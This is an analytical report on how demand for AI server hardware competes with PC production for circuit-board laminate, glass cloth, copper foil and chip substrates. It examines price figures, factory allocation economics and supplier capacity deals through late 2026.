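A laptop's main board is normally made of FR-4, a laminate unsuitable for the fast boards in an AI server, so HP's board supplier and Nvidia's order different laminates. But the companies that make those laminates, and the glass cloth and copper foil that go into them, can often produce either kind on the same equipment, and they earn more from the AI kind. The engineer Jan Pedersen argued in I-Connect007 in November 2026 that advanced and conventional boards do not have separate supply chains, and that competition elsewhere in the industry can affect even an ordinary six-layer board.

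The shortage reached FR-4 later than it reached advanced laminates. Dahlgren (2026), in *PCB material shortage spreads to standard FR-4 as structural shift deepens*, reports an August update by Raymond Goh, chief operating officer of the board supplier Confidee. Goh found that lead times for FR-4, which had held fairly steady while advanced laminates ran short, were now getting longer. The German board maker ILFA had already noticed longer waits in March, so when the shortage arrived probably depended on who was buying and where.

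### Glass cloth

Ordinary laminate contains a standard glass called E-glass. Many low-loss laminates use glass with a different composition, which lets signals travel faster and lose less energy. A year before Nikkei's report, Mark Goodwin, chief operating officer of the laminate maker Ventec, described glass suppliers redirecting their output to the low-loss types, which left less E-glass for FR-4 (*The Impact of the AI Boom on PCB and Raw Materials Supply*, 2025). According to Dahlgren, Goh says cloth producers are likewise adding capacity for advanced cloth by converting capacity that used to make conventional cloth.

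Looms can switch products much faster than glass furnaces. A furnace runs continuously for years, and changing its glass recipe usually means a long shutdown, often with a rebuild. Its owner will not do that for a price rise that might end within months, and will not quickly switch back afterwards. A loom can change to another yarn in days, so weavers can follow prices closely as long as they can get the yarn. They cannot easily buy more looms, because Toyota makes only 2,000 to 2,500 a year against demand of 6,000 to 7,000, according to Tstronic.

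The industry identifies cloth by style numbers, which describe the weave. Style 7628 is a heavy cloth, about 0.2 millimetres thick once it is part of a board. Style 2116 is thinner, and 1080 is less than half as thick as 7628. A laptop board that is one millimetre thick and has ten copper layers has nine gaps between them, each about 0.1 millimetres. Style 7628 is too thick for these gaps, so the board needs 2116, 1080 or an even thinner cloth.

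AI servers, like laptops, need thin glass cloth. Evertiq's *AI infrastructure boom reshapes electronics supply chain, says in4ma*, which summarises July 2026 research by the market analysts in4ma and EMSNOW, lists 1080, 106 and 104 among the styles in growing demand. The glass may differ in composition, but a loom weaving 1080 for server boards can't weave it for laptops at the same time. A cheap four-layer desktop board has more room for thick cloth, so it competes less directly with servers.

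Thick cloth has also run short. NCAB Group, which buys boards from many factories and resells them, reported in autumn 2026 that the prepreg shortage had started with 1080 and spread within months to every type, including 2116 and 7628. A 40-layer board has little use for cloth as thick as 7628, so AI buyers are unlikely to have bought it all. More likely, producers had moved equipment to other grades, although nervous customers building up stocks would have the same effect.

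In a joint analysis, the board suppliers Starteam Global and Würth Elektronik also name 1080 and 2116 as the prepregs under the most pressure. They do not expect the glass cloth shortage to ease significantly before 2028, according to Evertiq's *PCB material shortages intensify as AI infrastructure absorbs laminate capacity* (2026).

### Laminate and prepreg

A laminate factory can make more than one grade on the same coating machines and presses. A producer with an approved low-loss laminate can switch a coating line to it fairly quickly, probably in days, by cleaning the line and changing the resin, but other producers must first go through the long approval process. The established laminate makers can therefore abandon FR-4 much faster than a newcomer can replace them.

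The best-documented account of this switch comes from Edwin Roks, chief executive of TTM Technologies, an American board maker that buys laminate. He told investors on the company's second-quarter earnings call in August 2026 that laminate producers were trying to "shift away from lower complexity materials towards higher complexity products" (StatementDog, *TTM Technologies Inc (TTMI) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). He gave this as one reason car makers would account for only about 6% of TTM's sales in the third quarter, down from 8%.

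At TTM's forecast sales, 6% is about $67 million, down a sixth in three months from about $80 million in the second quarter. The laminate makers may not be the only cause. Roks called the pressure slight, left the full-year forecast for car boards unchanged and said TTM was already selective about such work. In April, according to MarketBeat (2026), the company had seen "some pressure" on lead times and prices, but nothing that kept it from meeting its goals.

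Up to June, TTM Technologies had added AI work without losing much car business. Its August quarterly filing shows car boards falling from 11% of sales to 8% in a year, while data centres and networking rose from 29% to 40% (TTM Technologies, 2026). But total sales grew by 37%, so car boards brought in almost as much money as they had a year earlier.

NCAB Group describes a more serious shortage. For laminate 1.5 millimetres thick, its factories were getting about 70% of their usual monthly volume from their main supplier and bidding on the open market for the rest. Two large Chinese producers had stopped making laminate 2.0 and 2.4 millimetres thick, and others were refusing new orders for it. NCAB sells boards, so it would benefit if customers ordered early, but its claims are specific enough that competitors could contradict them.

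The 70% figure for laminate supply does not necessarily apply to laptop board factories, because a laptop's main board is thinner than a single sheet of any of these laminates. The 1.5-millimetre sheet mostly suits boards with only two copper layers, such as those in many power supplies. Its supply still matters to PC makers because a PC cannot ship without its power supply. NCAB's finding about prepreg applies more directly to laptop board factories.

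NCAB also cites unnamed reports that supply is falling 8 million square metres a month short of demand as producers cut output of standard laminate. The ten-layer laptop board described earlier starts from four sheets of laminate of 0.03 square metres each, or 0.12 square metres in total. If the world buys around 250 million PCs a year and all of them have such a board, their main boards need about 2.5 million square metres a month. Scrap and larger desktop boards would raise this somewhat, but the reported gap would still be about three times the PC industry's entire need for main-board laminate. If the reported figure is roughly right, the PC industry is a fairly small buyer in a much larger shortage.

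The shortage has also led some laminate makers to confirm the price only when they deliver, Dahlgren reports. A board maker that has already quoted its customer a price must then pay whatever the laminate maker asks or lose its allocation to the next buyer.

### Copper foil, resin and drill bits

Goh and Goodwin both describe copper foil makers giving priority to the very smooth grades used in AI boards, and Goh says this has left both premium and standard foil short. To make foil, a factory plates copper from a chemical bath onto a slowly turning metal drum, peels it off as a continuous sheet, and treats the surface so that resin will stick to it. Very smooth foil needs a different bath and treatment and tends to come off the line more slowly, but a producer can adapt some of its existing equipment to make it.

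Foil seems to be a weaker explanation than glass, at least for 2026. Tstronic cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that demand for very smooth foil is about 679 tonnes a month and will pass 5,000 by 2029. Current demand is therefore about 8,000 tonnes a year, while the circuit board industry uses hundreds of thousands of tonnes of foil. Even if smooth foil takes several times as long to make, it should not yet displace much of the ordinary kind. NCAB's factories also described foil as a growing worry, whereas they were already short of laminate. If demand for smooth foil reaches 5,000 tonnes a month, foil could become a much bigger part of the problem.

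Goldman projects a shortfall of 28% in 2026 and 39% in 2027 only in advanced grades of smooth copper foil. Articles that describe this as a general copper foil shortage overstate the problem for PCs.

In April 2026, an attack on the Jubail petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia interrupted about 70% of the world's production of PPE, a resin for low-loss laminates, according to Tstronic. Laptop boards do not need PPE because they use FR-4, which is made with epoxy. The attack matters here mainly because it raised average board prices, which people then cite as evidence of the effect of AI demand.

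Starteam Global and Würth Elektronik report that tungsten carbide is scarce too. Every board factory needs it for drill bits, and AI boards wear bits out unusually fast, so server orders can also raise the cost of laptop boards when server boards use none of the same laminate.

### Board makers that drop standard boards

According to in4ma, some board makers have told existing customers that they will stop making standard boards to take on AI server projects, which have much higher margins. Evertiq does not name these board makers or say how many there are. The incentive is clear from TTM Technologies' accounts, where the commercial division's operating margin rose from 15.2% to 18.1% in a year, which the company attributes to higher volume, a better product mix and improved operations.

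A board maker that already has the machines for complex boards can quickly turn away simpler orders and use their production slots for complex ones. Factories that can make only simple boards cannot do this, so the customers who lose supply are those of the better-equipped factories. Laptop makers are more exposed than buyers of two-layer boards because a thin laptop board often needs laser-drilled holes and several rounds of pressing, as many AI boards do.

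In4ma also found suppliers asking for partial or full payment before accepting an order. Prepayment gives the supplier cash and discourages customers from ordering boards they may not want. In4ma's analysts were unsure whether it would reduce the over-ordering that usually accompanies a shortage. Large PC makers can afford to prepay, so the requirement may mostly deter smaller buyers.

Canon, a buyer outside the AI industry, blames AI-driven board shortages for a loss of about ¥90 billion in expected medical equipment sales, twice its earlier estimate, according to TechRadar. Unlike a board maker, Canon does not profit from the shortage, though companies often blame suppliers for missed sales.

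### How far prices have risen

The only copper foil price in this table comes from Maggie Wang's *June 2026 PCB Industry Update* (2026), a post for the Chinese board maker AnyPCBA. The other figures come from Tstronic's compilation and in4ma's research.

| Product and place | Period | Price change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR-4 laminate from Kingboard, China | July 2025 to June 2026 | RMB 70 to RMB 260 a sheet | Tstronic |
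| Laminate of all grades, imported into South Korea | Year to March 2026 | Up 74.5%, to $20,728 a ton | Tstronic |
| Materials from Resonac and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, Japan | March and April 2026 | Up 30% at each company | Tstronic |
| Copper foil, region unspecified | January to June 2026 | Up 30% | Wang |
| Circuit boards, region unspecified | First half of 2026 | Up by as much as 40% | Evertiq |

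The Kingboard figure is the most relevant to PCs but also the hardest to accept at face value. RMB 260 is 3.7 times RMB 70. Tstronic counts eight to ten rounds of increases at Kingboard between February 2025 and mid-2026, and even if all ten came after July, they would have to average 14% each. The same guide also reports that FR-4 prices in China only "more than doubled" in a year. The two sheet prices may refer to different thicknesses, or one may be a contract price and the other an emergency price. It is safer to say that the price had at least doubled by June, before Kingboard's further 10% rise at the end of August. Even a 3.7-fold increase is far below the twelvefold increase in Nikkei's report.

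Tstronic takes the closely timed price increases at Kingboard and the Japanese companies as a sign of coordination. The companies may have coordinated, but those that buy the same kinds of copper, glass and resin would tend to raise prices at about the same time anyway.

The 40% figure for boards needs more caution. In4ma gives it as the maximum increase for the first half of the year and links it partly to the PPE disruption. Tstronic reports that board prices rose 40% in April alone. AnyPCBA's post gives "more than 40%" as the increase in the price of PPE itself, which according to Tstronic rose fivefold. Since the same number appears with three different meanings, somebody probably copied it carelessly. A figure that depends on PPE is also a poor guide to the price of an FR-4 board.

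If laminate and prepreg made up a quarter of the price of an ordinary board in 2025, doubling their cost would make the board roughly 25% more expensive, assuming the board maker passes on exactly the added cost. This fits AnyPCBA's forecast that board prices will rise 15 to 30% during 2026, with larger increases for high-end boards. At 3.7 times the old laminate price, the same board would cost about 68% more.

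### Idle factories during a shortage

The same AnyPCBA post contains the main evidence against a general shortage of boards. In June 2026, according to Wang, less than 60% of factory capacity for standard two- to four-layer boards was in use, and small and medium-sized board makers were in a price war. Wang concludes that the industry lacked high-end capacity and had too much low-end capacity.

Wang gives no source for the 60%. AnyPCBA makes boards in small and medium runs, so it knows this part of the market, but it also has an interest in telling engineers that complex boards are scarce and simple ones are not. The claim is still plausible, because simple boards are the easiest to make, many factories in China make them, and demand for PCs was weak. It also fits the lead times of a few weeks that Tstronic reported for FR-4 laminate in mid-2026, which were longer than normal but not severe.

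Whether it still held by autumn is harder to establish, because a utilisation figure does not show why a factory is idle. In June, the price war pointed to a lack of orders. By the time of NCAB's report, a factory with plenty of orders could have been running at 70% because it was getting only 70% of the laminate it needed. Prices help to distinguish the two cases, because factories short of orders cut prices to win work, while factories short of laminate bid against each other for material. NCAB described such bidding.

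The two situations may also be connected. When laminate costs double, a small board maker in a price war cannot easily pass on the increase, so it loses money on each order and eventually turns work away or closes. The spare capacity that existed in June could therefore have shrunk by autumn, although no published count of closures shows by how much.

For simple PC boards, such as those in power supplies and battery packs, the evidence points to a shortage of materials rather than factories. In a November alert, the Global Electronics Association estimated that Southeast Asia and China had each attracted at least $10 billion for new board plants in three years, but warned that the new lines need the same scarce materials, according to Evertiq.

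Laptop main boards are a less clear case. Idle lines for two- and four-layer boards cannot make them, and they compete with AI boards for some of the same factories. A shortage of suitable factories probably adds to the shortage of materials, but only the materials shortage has anything like figures to support it. The main evidence for the factory shortage comes from In4ma's unnamed board makers.

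### Why so little is invested in ordinary boards

High prices normally attract new producers, but an investor in ordinary boards has to believe that demand will last after a new line has paid for itself. The market research firm Yole expects boards with 18 or more layers to grow by 15.7% a year through 2031, and boards with four to six layers by 2.3%, Evertiq reports. At those rates, the market for boards with 18 or more layers would double in five years, while the market for four- to six-layer boards would grow by 12%.

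Even the 12% growth that Yole forecasts may not mean more boards. Market researchers usually forecast sales in dollars, and board prices seem to have risen by more than 12% in 2026 alone. If Yole's forecast is in dollars and prices stay at their new level, sales could match it even if factories make fewer four- and six-layer boards in 2031 than in 2025.

Laptop main boards have eight to twelve layers, which puts them between Yole's two groups. Their growth rate is presumably in between too, but it is unlikely to be near the top of the range because the market depends on PC sales.

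Yole also estimates that AI-grade boards and materials make up about 30% of the circuit board market and will make up more than half by 2031. A laminate maker planning a new factory can therefore earn a higher margin in the fast-growing part of the market by making low-loss material. If it builds for FR-4 instead, it risks competitors moving their converted lines back to FR-4 if AI demand weakens, which would lower prices just as the factory opened. Board makers face a similar choice. Wang reports that the leading ones are putting their tens of billions of yuan into AI boards, high-density boards and substrates, and none of it into ordinary boards. The high-density lines could eventually make boards for laptops if AI customers leave any of that capacity free.

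## How AI chips compete with PC chips for substrates

AI servers and laptops use different grades of circuit board, but the main processors in both sit on ABF substrates. DIGITIMES reports in *AI chip boom strains ABF substrate supply chain* that custom AI chips and network chips use them too. A few companies make most of these substrates, so orders from Nvidia and Intel can compete for the same production line. HP and Dell would notice a substrate shortage only as a shortage of processors, graphics chips or memory.

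### How much substrate an accelerator uses

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Its substrate is larger than a laptop processor's and has more build-up layers, and the manufacturer usually has to scrap more of them. A rough formula combines these:

$$\text{capacity used} \approx \frac{\text{area} \times \text{build-up layers}}{\text{yield}}$$

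Layers matter because the manufacturer adds them in sequence, so a substrate with more of them goes through the same machines more often.

Intel has published the package size and layer structure of Ponte Vecchio, a supercomputer accelerator that went on sale in 2023. It also lists the package size of the Core Ultra 7 155H, a laptop processor from the same year, but not its number of layers. In the table, the laptop chip's four build-up layers on each side and the yields for both chips are assumptions.

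| | Ponte Vecchio | Core Ultra 7 155H |
|---|---|---|
| Package size | 77.5 × 62.5 mm | 50 × 25 mm |
| Area | 48.4 cm² | 12.5 cm² |
| Build-up layers, both sides together | 22 | 8 (assumed) |
| Yield | 70% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) |
| Build-up layer processed per good substrate | about 1,520 cm² | about 110 cm² |

On these numbers, the accelerator uses about 14 times as much capacity as the laptop processor. The ratio is 18 if the laptop chip has six build-up layers in total, and 11 if it has ten.

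The yields are the weakest part of the calculation. If defects were equally common on every square centimetre of every layer, a process that made 90% of laptop substrates correctly would make only about 33% of accelerator substrates correctly, and the ratio would rise to about 30. Manufacturers probably do better, because they run their most expensive products on their best lines. But new designs are getting harder to make. The market research firm Counterpoint Research points out that some now have small electrical components embedded in the substrate, and one faulty component means scrapping the whole package.

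Ponte Vecchio is also an old design. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) reports that the substrate of Nvidia's Rubin GPU has a significantly larger area and more layers than its predecessor's. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* gives the interposer, the layer that joins several chips inside a package, as 814 square millimetres for Nvidia's Hopper generation and 1,700 for Blackwell. Those look like the areas of the processor chips alone. An interposer also has to hold the memory beside them, and the substrate underneath is larger still, so the figures can't be used in the formula.

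The ratio helps compare AI demand with the whole PC market. Intel's chief executive and chief financial officer, Tan and Zinsner (2026), estimated in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* that customers bought more than 290 million PCs in 2025. In October Intel expected about 12% fewer in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说”* (2026) (roughly, "Intel: PCs slump first, and the foundry business is still 'for later'"). That would be about 255 million PCs. If each had a processor like the 155H, about 18 million accelerators the size of Ponte Vecchio would use as much build-up capacity as all of them.

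By the same arithmetic, the fall of 35 million PCs would free enough capacity for about 2.5 million accelerators. The actual number would be lower, because a line that can align eight layers on a small substrate may not be able to align 22 on a large one.

### How T-glass keeps a package flat

A packaging company attaches the chip to the substrate with solder, which sets at a little over 200 degrees. As the package cools, the substrate shrinks more than the chip. Because the solder holds them together, the package bends into a shallow dome. If it bends too far, some of the solder balls underneath will not touch the circuit board, or the joints under the chip may crack.

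A 50-millimetre piece of silicon shrinks by about 0.03 millimetres when it cools by 200 degrees. A substrate core made with ordinary glass can shrink several times as much. The resin and copper cause most of the core's shrinkage, but the glass cloth restrains them, and a cloth that hardly changes length restrains them better. T-glass expands roughly half as much as the E-glass in ordinary laminate, and about as much as silicon.

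Warping is worse in larger packages because, for the same curvature, the height of the dome grows with the square of the package's length. A package 77.5 millimetres long rises 2.4 times as far in the middle as one 50 millimetres long. This is why makers of large AI chips need T-glass most. E-glass mainly goes into the substrates of simpler chips such as microcontrollers and older phone processors, according to Tom's Hardware.

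PC processors certainly compete with AI chips for ABF substrate lines, but how much they compete for T-glass is less certain. Takashi Enomoto, a Bank of America analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes thick T-glass as a material for both GPU and CPU packages, but he does not distinguish server processors from PC ones. A small laptop package with a thin core might use T-glass or another type of glass.

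### Nittobo's share and its new capacity

Glass with a lot of silica expands less but melts at a higher temperature. According to Tom's Hardware, T-glass makers need special electric furnaces that run at 1,600 to 1,700 degrees, and they then have to draw the melt into very fine yarn and weave it without defects. Nittobo also has its own glass recipe and a production method that competitors have struggled to copy. Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese companies are trying to make similar cloth, but their yields are still too low for them to take much of the market.

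Reports put Nittobo's market share at either about 90% or about 70%, probably because the figures cover different products. TrendForce puts its share at about 90% for T-glass and 60–70% for NER-glass, which is used in fast circuit boards for servers and network switches. NER-glass reduces signal loss but does not particularly help keep a package flat. The 70% figure for "AI glass cloth" may be the NER-glass share or an average of the two.

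The claim that Nittobo is in effect the only supplier is narrower than the other two. An earlier TrendForce article, citing the Taiwanese site TechNews, limits it to stable mass production of the top grade, so all three claims can be true. A rival with part of the remaining 10% may be unable to supply what a large accelerator needs if it requires the top grade.

The T-glass shortage began well before the circuit board shortage. *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up* (Wang and Wang) dates it to the end of 2024. In November 2025, Taiwanese substrate makers expected their 2026 T-glass supply to fall 10–20% short of what they needed, according to DIGITIMES. By June 2026, low-expansion cloth was among the scarcest kinds of glass cloth. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reported that laminate makers' orders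 had left both Nittobo and Taiwan Glass short of capacity.

Nittobo expects to reach three times its 2025 capacity in the financial year ending March 2029, so headlines about it "tripling capacity in 2027" are misleading. The company is spending ¥15 billion on its base in Fukushima, with new facilities due in 2027, TrendForce reports. The new plant will ship its first cloth in July 2027, according to *What Does Nittobo Do?* (Sean, 2026), an investor's guide based on the company's filings. In November 2026, Nittobo added another ¥20 billion to the plan, which should bring capacity to 3.6 times the 2025 level a year after the tripling, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026), which also reports that the shortage is getting worse.

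Weaving is easier to expand than yarn production. Nan Ya Plastics, one of Nittobo's main competitors, will weave about 20% of Nittobo's cloth by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Sean considers yarn the harder problem because every extra tonne needs furnace capacity. Nittobo is doubling capacity in Taiwan, where it makes yarn, but TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* lists the target date as March 2028. A new weaving plant in Fukushima needs enough yarn to run at full speed, so shipments will probably start small in July 2027.

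Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said of the planned tripling that "even this expansion will not be enough". Hayashi has an interest in customers believing this, but Nittobo has been less eager to profit from the shortage than many other suppliers. T-glass prices rose by 20–30%, and in August the company said it had largely finished its planned price increases and was not preparing more. Nittobo is also investing in line with his forecast, with planned capital spending of ¥45 billion for the year to March 2027, about twice the previous year's, according to Sean.

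### ABF film and the companies that make substrates

Ajinomoto has an even stronger position in ABF film than Nittobo has in T-glass. Industry estimates usually put its market share above 95%. In 2025 it was planning to increase its capacity by about half by 2030, a slower expansion than Nittobo's.

ABF film is not necessarily the main problem. "ABF shortage" nearly always refers to finished substrates, which can run short for lack of glass cloth or machine time even when film is plentiful. Bilal Hachemi, who follows the substrate industry for the research firm Yole, told Tom's Hardware that any increase in demand for ABF film or T-glass could cause a shortage, because the industry's thin margins have left it with little spare capacity. For film, this is a warning of a possible shortage, whereas reports on T-glass describe an actual one. Substrate makers see materials as a bigger risk than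 machines, and Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026) says glass cloth is holding them up.

Six companies matter most for PC and AI chips:

- Ibiden, in Japan, grew with Intel's processors and now also supplies Nvidia, so PC and AI chips compete for capacity inside one company.
- Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, in Taiwan, restarted their expansion plans in 2026 after holding back since the slump of 2023. Wang (2026), in *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play*, reports that they had two to three years of orders in view and were aiming the new capacity at makers of GPUs, CPUs and custom chips.
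- AT&S, in Austria, has substrate factories in China and Malaysia, and AMD is a customer of the Malaysian one.
- Samsung Electro-Mechanics, in South Korea, is expanding with money that reportedly comes partly from Nvidia and Tesla.

Little of this helped in 2026. Counterpoint expected no factories on new sites before 2027 and a shortage of about 20% until then. In a July report, *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, Wang (2026) forecasts that the pressure will last through 2028. These forecasts rest mostly on statements from substrate makers and their customers, and similar forecasts made in 2021 had proved wrong by 2023. Counterpoint argues that this time is different because companies building AI systems are driving demand, whereas the last boom depended on people buying PCs to work from home.

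Higher substrate prices should hardly affect what a PC costs. Counterpoint expected increases of 3–5% a quarter in the first half of 2026. If a laptop processor's substrate cost $5 at the start of the year, two increases of 5% would add about 50 cents. A shortage of substrates is a much bigger problem, because a processor maker cannot sell a chip without one.

### Why HP and Dell were short of processors

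In spring 2026, companies including HP and Dell reported that processor delays had worsened in recent months, according to TechSpot's summary of Nikkei Asia's reporting. One server manufacturer's lead time had grown from two weeks to several months. TechSpot does not mention substrates as a cause.

Intel mostly blames its own chip factories for its CPU shortage. The shortage it first described in October 2025 mainly affected chips made with its older Intel 10 and Intel 7 processes, according to CRN's *How Intel Got Caught Off Guard By A CPU Shortage Again*. Intel did not plan to expand those production lines. TrendForce reports that Intel's chief financial officer, Dave Zinsner, also said industry-wide problems with substrates made the shortage worse.

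The timing also suggests a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. Intel had met demand in late 2025 partly by selling from stock, which ran out by January. It had started switching wafer production from PC chips to server chips the previous summer, but a wafer takes months to process, so the extra server chips would not be ready until late in the first quarter. Zinsner therefore expected supply to be tightest that quarter, with PC revenue falling more than server revenue because servers had priority. Tom's Hardware's *'We can't completely vacate the client market' says Intel* reports that he told analysts Intel could not abandon the PC market completely. The wafer shortage would roughly explain the timing of HP's and Dell's complaints without a separate substrate problem.

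AMD does not own chip factories, so it has to compete with other chip designers for production at companies such as TSMC. TechSpot says AMD was more exposed than Intel because of this competition, which also reflects a shortage of wafers.

Nobody has published a breakdown of how many processors were missing because of substrates. Zinsner's January remarks come closest to linking substrates with PCs. He listed memory, flash storage and substrates as components under growing pressure, and warned that rising component prices could limit Intel's revenue, especially from PCs. That warning is about the cost of PCs and demand for them, and does not show that finished PC chips were waiting for substrates.

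In April, Tan and Zinsner reported that demand for PC processors still exceeded supply and that memory, wafers and substrates were all raising costs. By July, they described the shortage of all three as one of the worst in the industry's history, and Intel was "actively securing supply of substrates and memory". They did not distinguish substrates for PC chips from those for servers in either set of remarks.

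In October 2026, Intel for the first time clearly blamed substrates for a shortage of its products, in this case server processors. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said that an industry-wide shortage of "advanced organic substrates" was limiting output of chips that use EMIB (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). EMIB, a packaging method used in Intel's recent Xeon server processors, connects neighbouring chips through small pieces of silicon in the substrate. The other two causes Tan gave were low yields and slow production on the Intel 3 process, and an explosion at a factory in Israel, so substrates were only part of the problem even for servers.

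Core Ultra laptop processors also contain several chips, but these sit on a shared silicon base, and the substrate under it is simpler. The shortage Tan described therefore does not necessarily apply to them. It could still affect them indirectly if substrate makers made fewer laptop substrates in order to make more for Xeon, or if Intel used its share of scarce T-glass for Xeon first. Both would make commercial sense, since Intel was already giving servers priority in its own factories, but Intel and its suppliers do not appear to have said publicly that either happened.

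By October, a lack of PC processors was also no longer the main problem. Tan said that PC makers were cutting their stocks because expensive memory had reduced sales, and Intel expected its PC revenue to fall by about 20% in one quarter. If substrates had been limiting the supply of PC processors, customers would have been waiting for deliveries instead of cutting orders. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop CPU shipments crater 20% amid high component costs* describes Intel as flooding the laptop market with processors. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’* that AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, also expects PC revenue to decline over the next year and blames memory.

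If substrate shortages did reduce the supply of PC processors in 2026, they most likely did so in the first half of the year, when demand still exceeded supply. The weak PC market has since hidden any such effect. According to 华尔街见闻, Intel expects PC sales to fall by about another 10% in 2027. That would keep demand for PC substrates low even if AI chips take more of the capacity.

### Substrates for memory and storage

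The BT substrates under most memory and flash storage chips also contain glass cloth. This was traditionally E-glass, so for years these substrates had little effect on the supply of T-glass, until manufacturers of advanced devices started moving to very thin T-glass. According to a JPMorgan note cited by Tom's Hardware, the main uses are smartphone memory and packages that combine several chips. Thin packages have less material to resist bending, so even small ones benefit from low-expansion glass.

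These buyers compete with the AI market for Nittobo's output. The company has favoured thick T-glass for that market in recent years, according to Tom's Hardware, and now also has to meet growing demand for thin T-glass. Thick and thin T-glass use different yarns and weaves, but both need glass from the same sort of furnace.

There is fairly good evidence that this has made BT substrates scarce, although it comes mainly from one publication, DIGITIMES. In December 2025, DIGITIMES reported that a lack of T-glass was tightening BT supply as memory demand rose, and a month later that the shortage had spread to the memory market. Memory makers were also asking substrate makers for long-term contracts, which they would have little reason to do if BT substrates were easy to get. This evidence doesn't show how many memory chips went unsold for lack of a substrate.

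The soldered low-power memory in thin laptops is probably the most exposed, because phones use the same type. Plug-in memory modules and ordinary solid-state drives can more easily keep using E-glass. But memory chips were also scarce throughout 2026, and a manufacturer that cannot make enough chips has no use for more substrates. A BT shortage would reduce PC supply only if it became more severe than the chip shortage, and the public evidence does not show that it has.

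## Who gets scarce boards and substrates

When a factory has too many orders, the profit each order brings per hour on the scarcest machine is a better guide to which to accept than the price per board, because some boards occupy the machines for much longer than others. If the presses are full and the drills have time to spare, extra drilling costs the factory very little, but every extra hour on the press means turning away another order.

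$$\text{profit per hour} = \frac{\text{sales from the batch} - \text{direct costs}}{\text{hours on the scarcest machine}}$$

### When a $15 board beats a $600 board

In this invented example, a factory can make both laptop boards and AI server boards, and its press is the bottleneck. Direct costs are the expenses, such as materials, that the factory would avoid by refusing an order.

| | Laptop boards | AI server boards |
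|---|---|---|
| Good boards per batch | 800 | 30 (of 40 started) |
| Price per board | $15 | $600 |
| Sales | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Direct costs | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Profit | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Press time | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| Profit per press hour | $800 | $400 |

The AI batch earns more in total, but the laptop boards earn twice as much per press hour, so they get the slot. To match them, the AI batch would have to earn 15 hours × $800 per hour = $12,000. Adding direct costs brings the revenue needed to $24,000 for 30 good boards, or $800 each. Above that price, the AI boards would get the slot.

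If the AI customer offers $1,000, its batch earns $1,200 per press hour. The laptop maker can match this by paying $17.50 a board instead of $15. That 17% increase is enough to offset a 67% increase in the AI customer's price, and the extra $2.50 is a small part of the cost of a laptop.

Which boards a factory favours depends on its bottleneck. If the drills were full instead, and the laptop batch needed 8 hours of drilling and the AI batch 60, the factory would choose the $15 laptop boards even over the $1,000 AI boards, because they would earn $500 per hour of drilling rather than $300. A factory short of laminate would compare earnings per square metre, which favours small, valuable boards such as laptop main boards over large, cheap ones.

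On this arithmetic, PC makers should be able to keep many of their production slots by paying somewhat more. But they can only bid for capacity that is still for sale, and AI customers have been reserving capacity years ahead.

### Contracts, prepayments and stakes

A production line needs several years to earn back its cost, so a high price this month is not enough to justify building one. The supplier also cares how long a customer will commit and what happens if the customer changes its mind. Wang (2026), in *AI customers seek 3-year partnerships*, reports from October's circuit board trade show in Taipei that AI customers want three-year partnerships. A PC maker would find it hard to commit to a particular board for that long, since it usually replaces a laptop design sooner.

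Some customers prepay for part of their future deliveries, and the supplier typically deducts the money from later invoices. The supplier can borrow less to buy machines, and it has some protection if the orders never come. The customer takes on the risk of the factory opening late or of no longer needing the parts.

An equity stake secures supply less directly. As a part-owner, the customer gets back some of what it pays in higher prices, and management may listen to it more closely. But shares do not entitle it to boards, so Amazon's stake in Gold Circuit Electronics, a Taiwanese maker of server boards, would secure supply only if it came with a purchase agreement.

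Suppliers also have a reason not to sell everything to the richest customer. A board maker that gives Nvidia all its capacity has no other customers to fill the factory if Nvidia's orders fall. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that substrate makers are spreading capacity among several buyers for this reason, and that AMD, Intel and Broadcom are willing to share the risk of expansion. According to TrendForce, Unimicron, a long-standing partner of Intel, planned to add customers outside CoWoS in the second half of 2026. CoWoS is the TSMC packaging method used for many AI chips.

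A substrate maker that diversifies from Nvidia to Intel or AMD may not help PC makers much, because Intel and AMD sell both PC and server processors, and the substrates can still go to data centres.

### What Nvidia has announced

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia announced expansion deals with six suppliers, three of which make substrates. *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (roughly, "Nvidia and six supply-chain partners expand capacity") gives the terms of each deal (杨, 2026). In November, Nvidia added an agreement with a fourth substrate maker, Kinsus, and amended its agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics (NVIDIA, 2026).

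| Supplier | Arrangement | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Japan | Prepayment of several billion dollars to reserve capacity at its Ono plant | Three times the plant's current capacity, with new output starting in the first quarter of 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, South Korea | Supply from existing lines at once, plus upgrades and new plants in Sejong and Busan | A "significant" share of its yearly substrate capacity for Nvidia by 2028 |
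| Unimicron, Taiwan | Capacity reservation agreement | New output from the second quarter of 2027, full production by mid-2028 |
| Kinsus, Taiwan | Multi-year agreement for lines dedicated to Nvidia | Growth of more than 3.5 times, with production starting in the second half of 2027 and the full addition due in the third quarter of 2028 |

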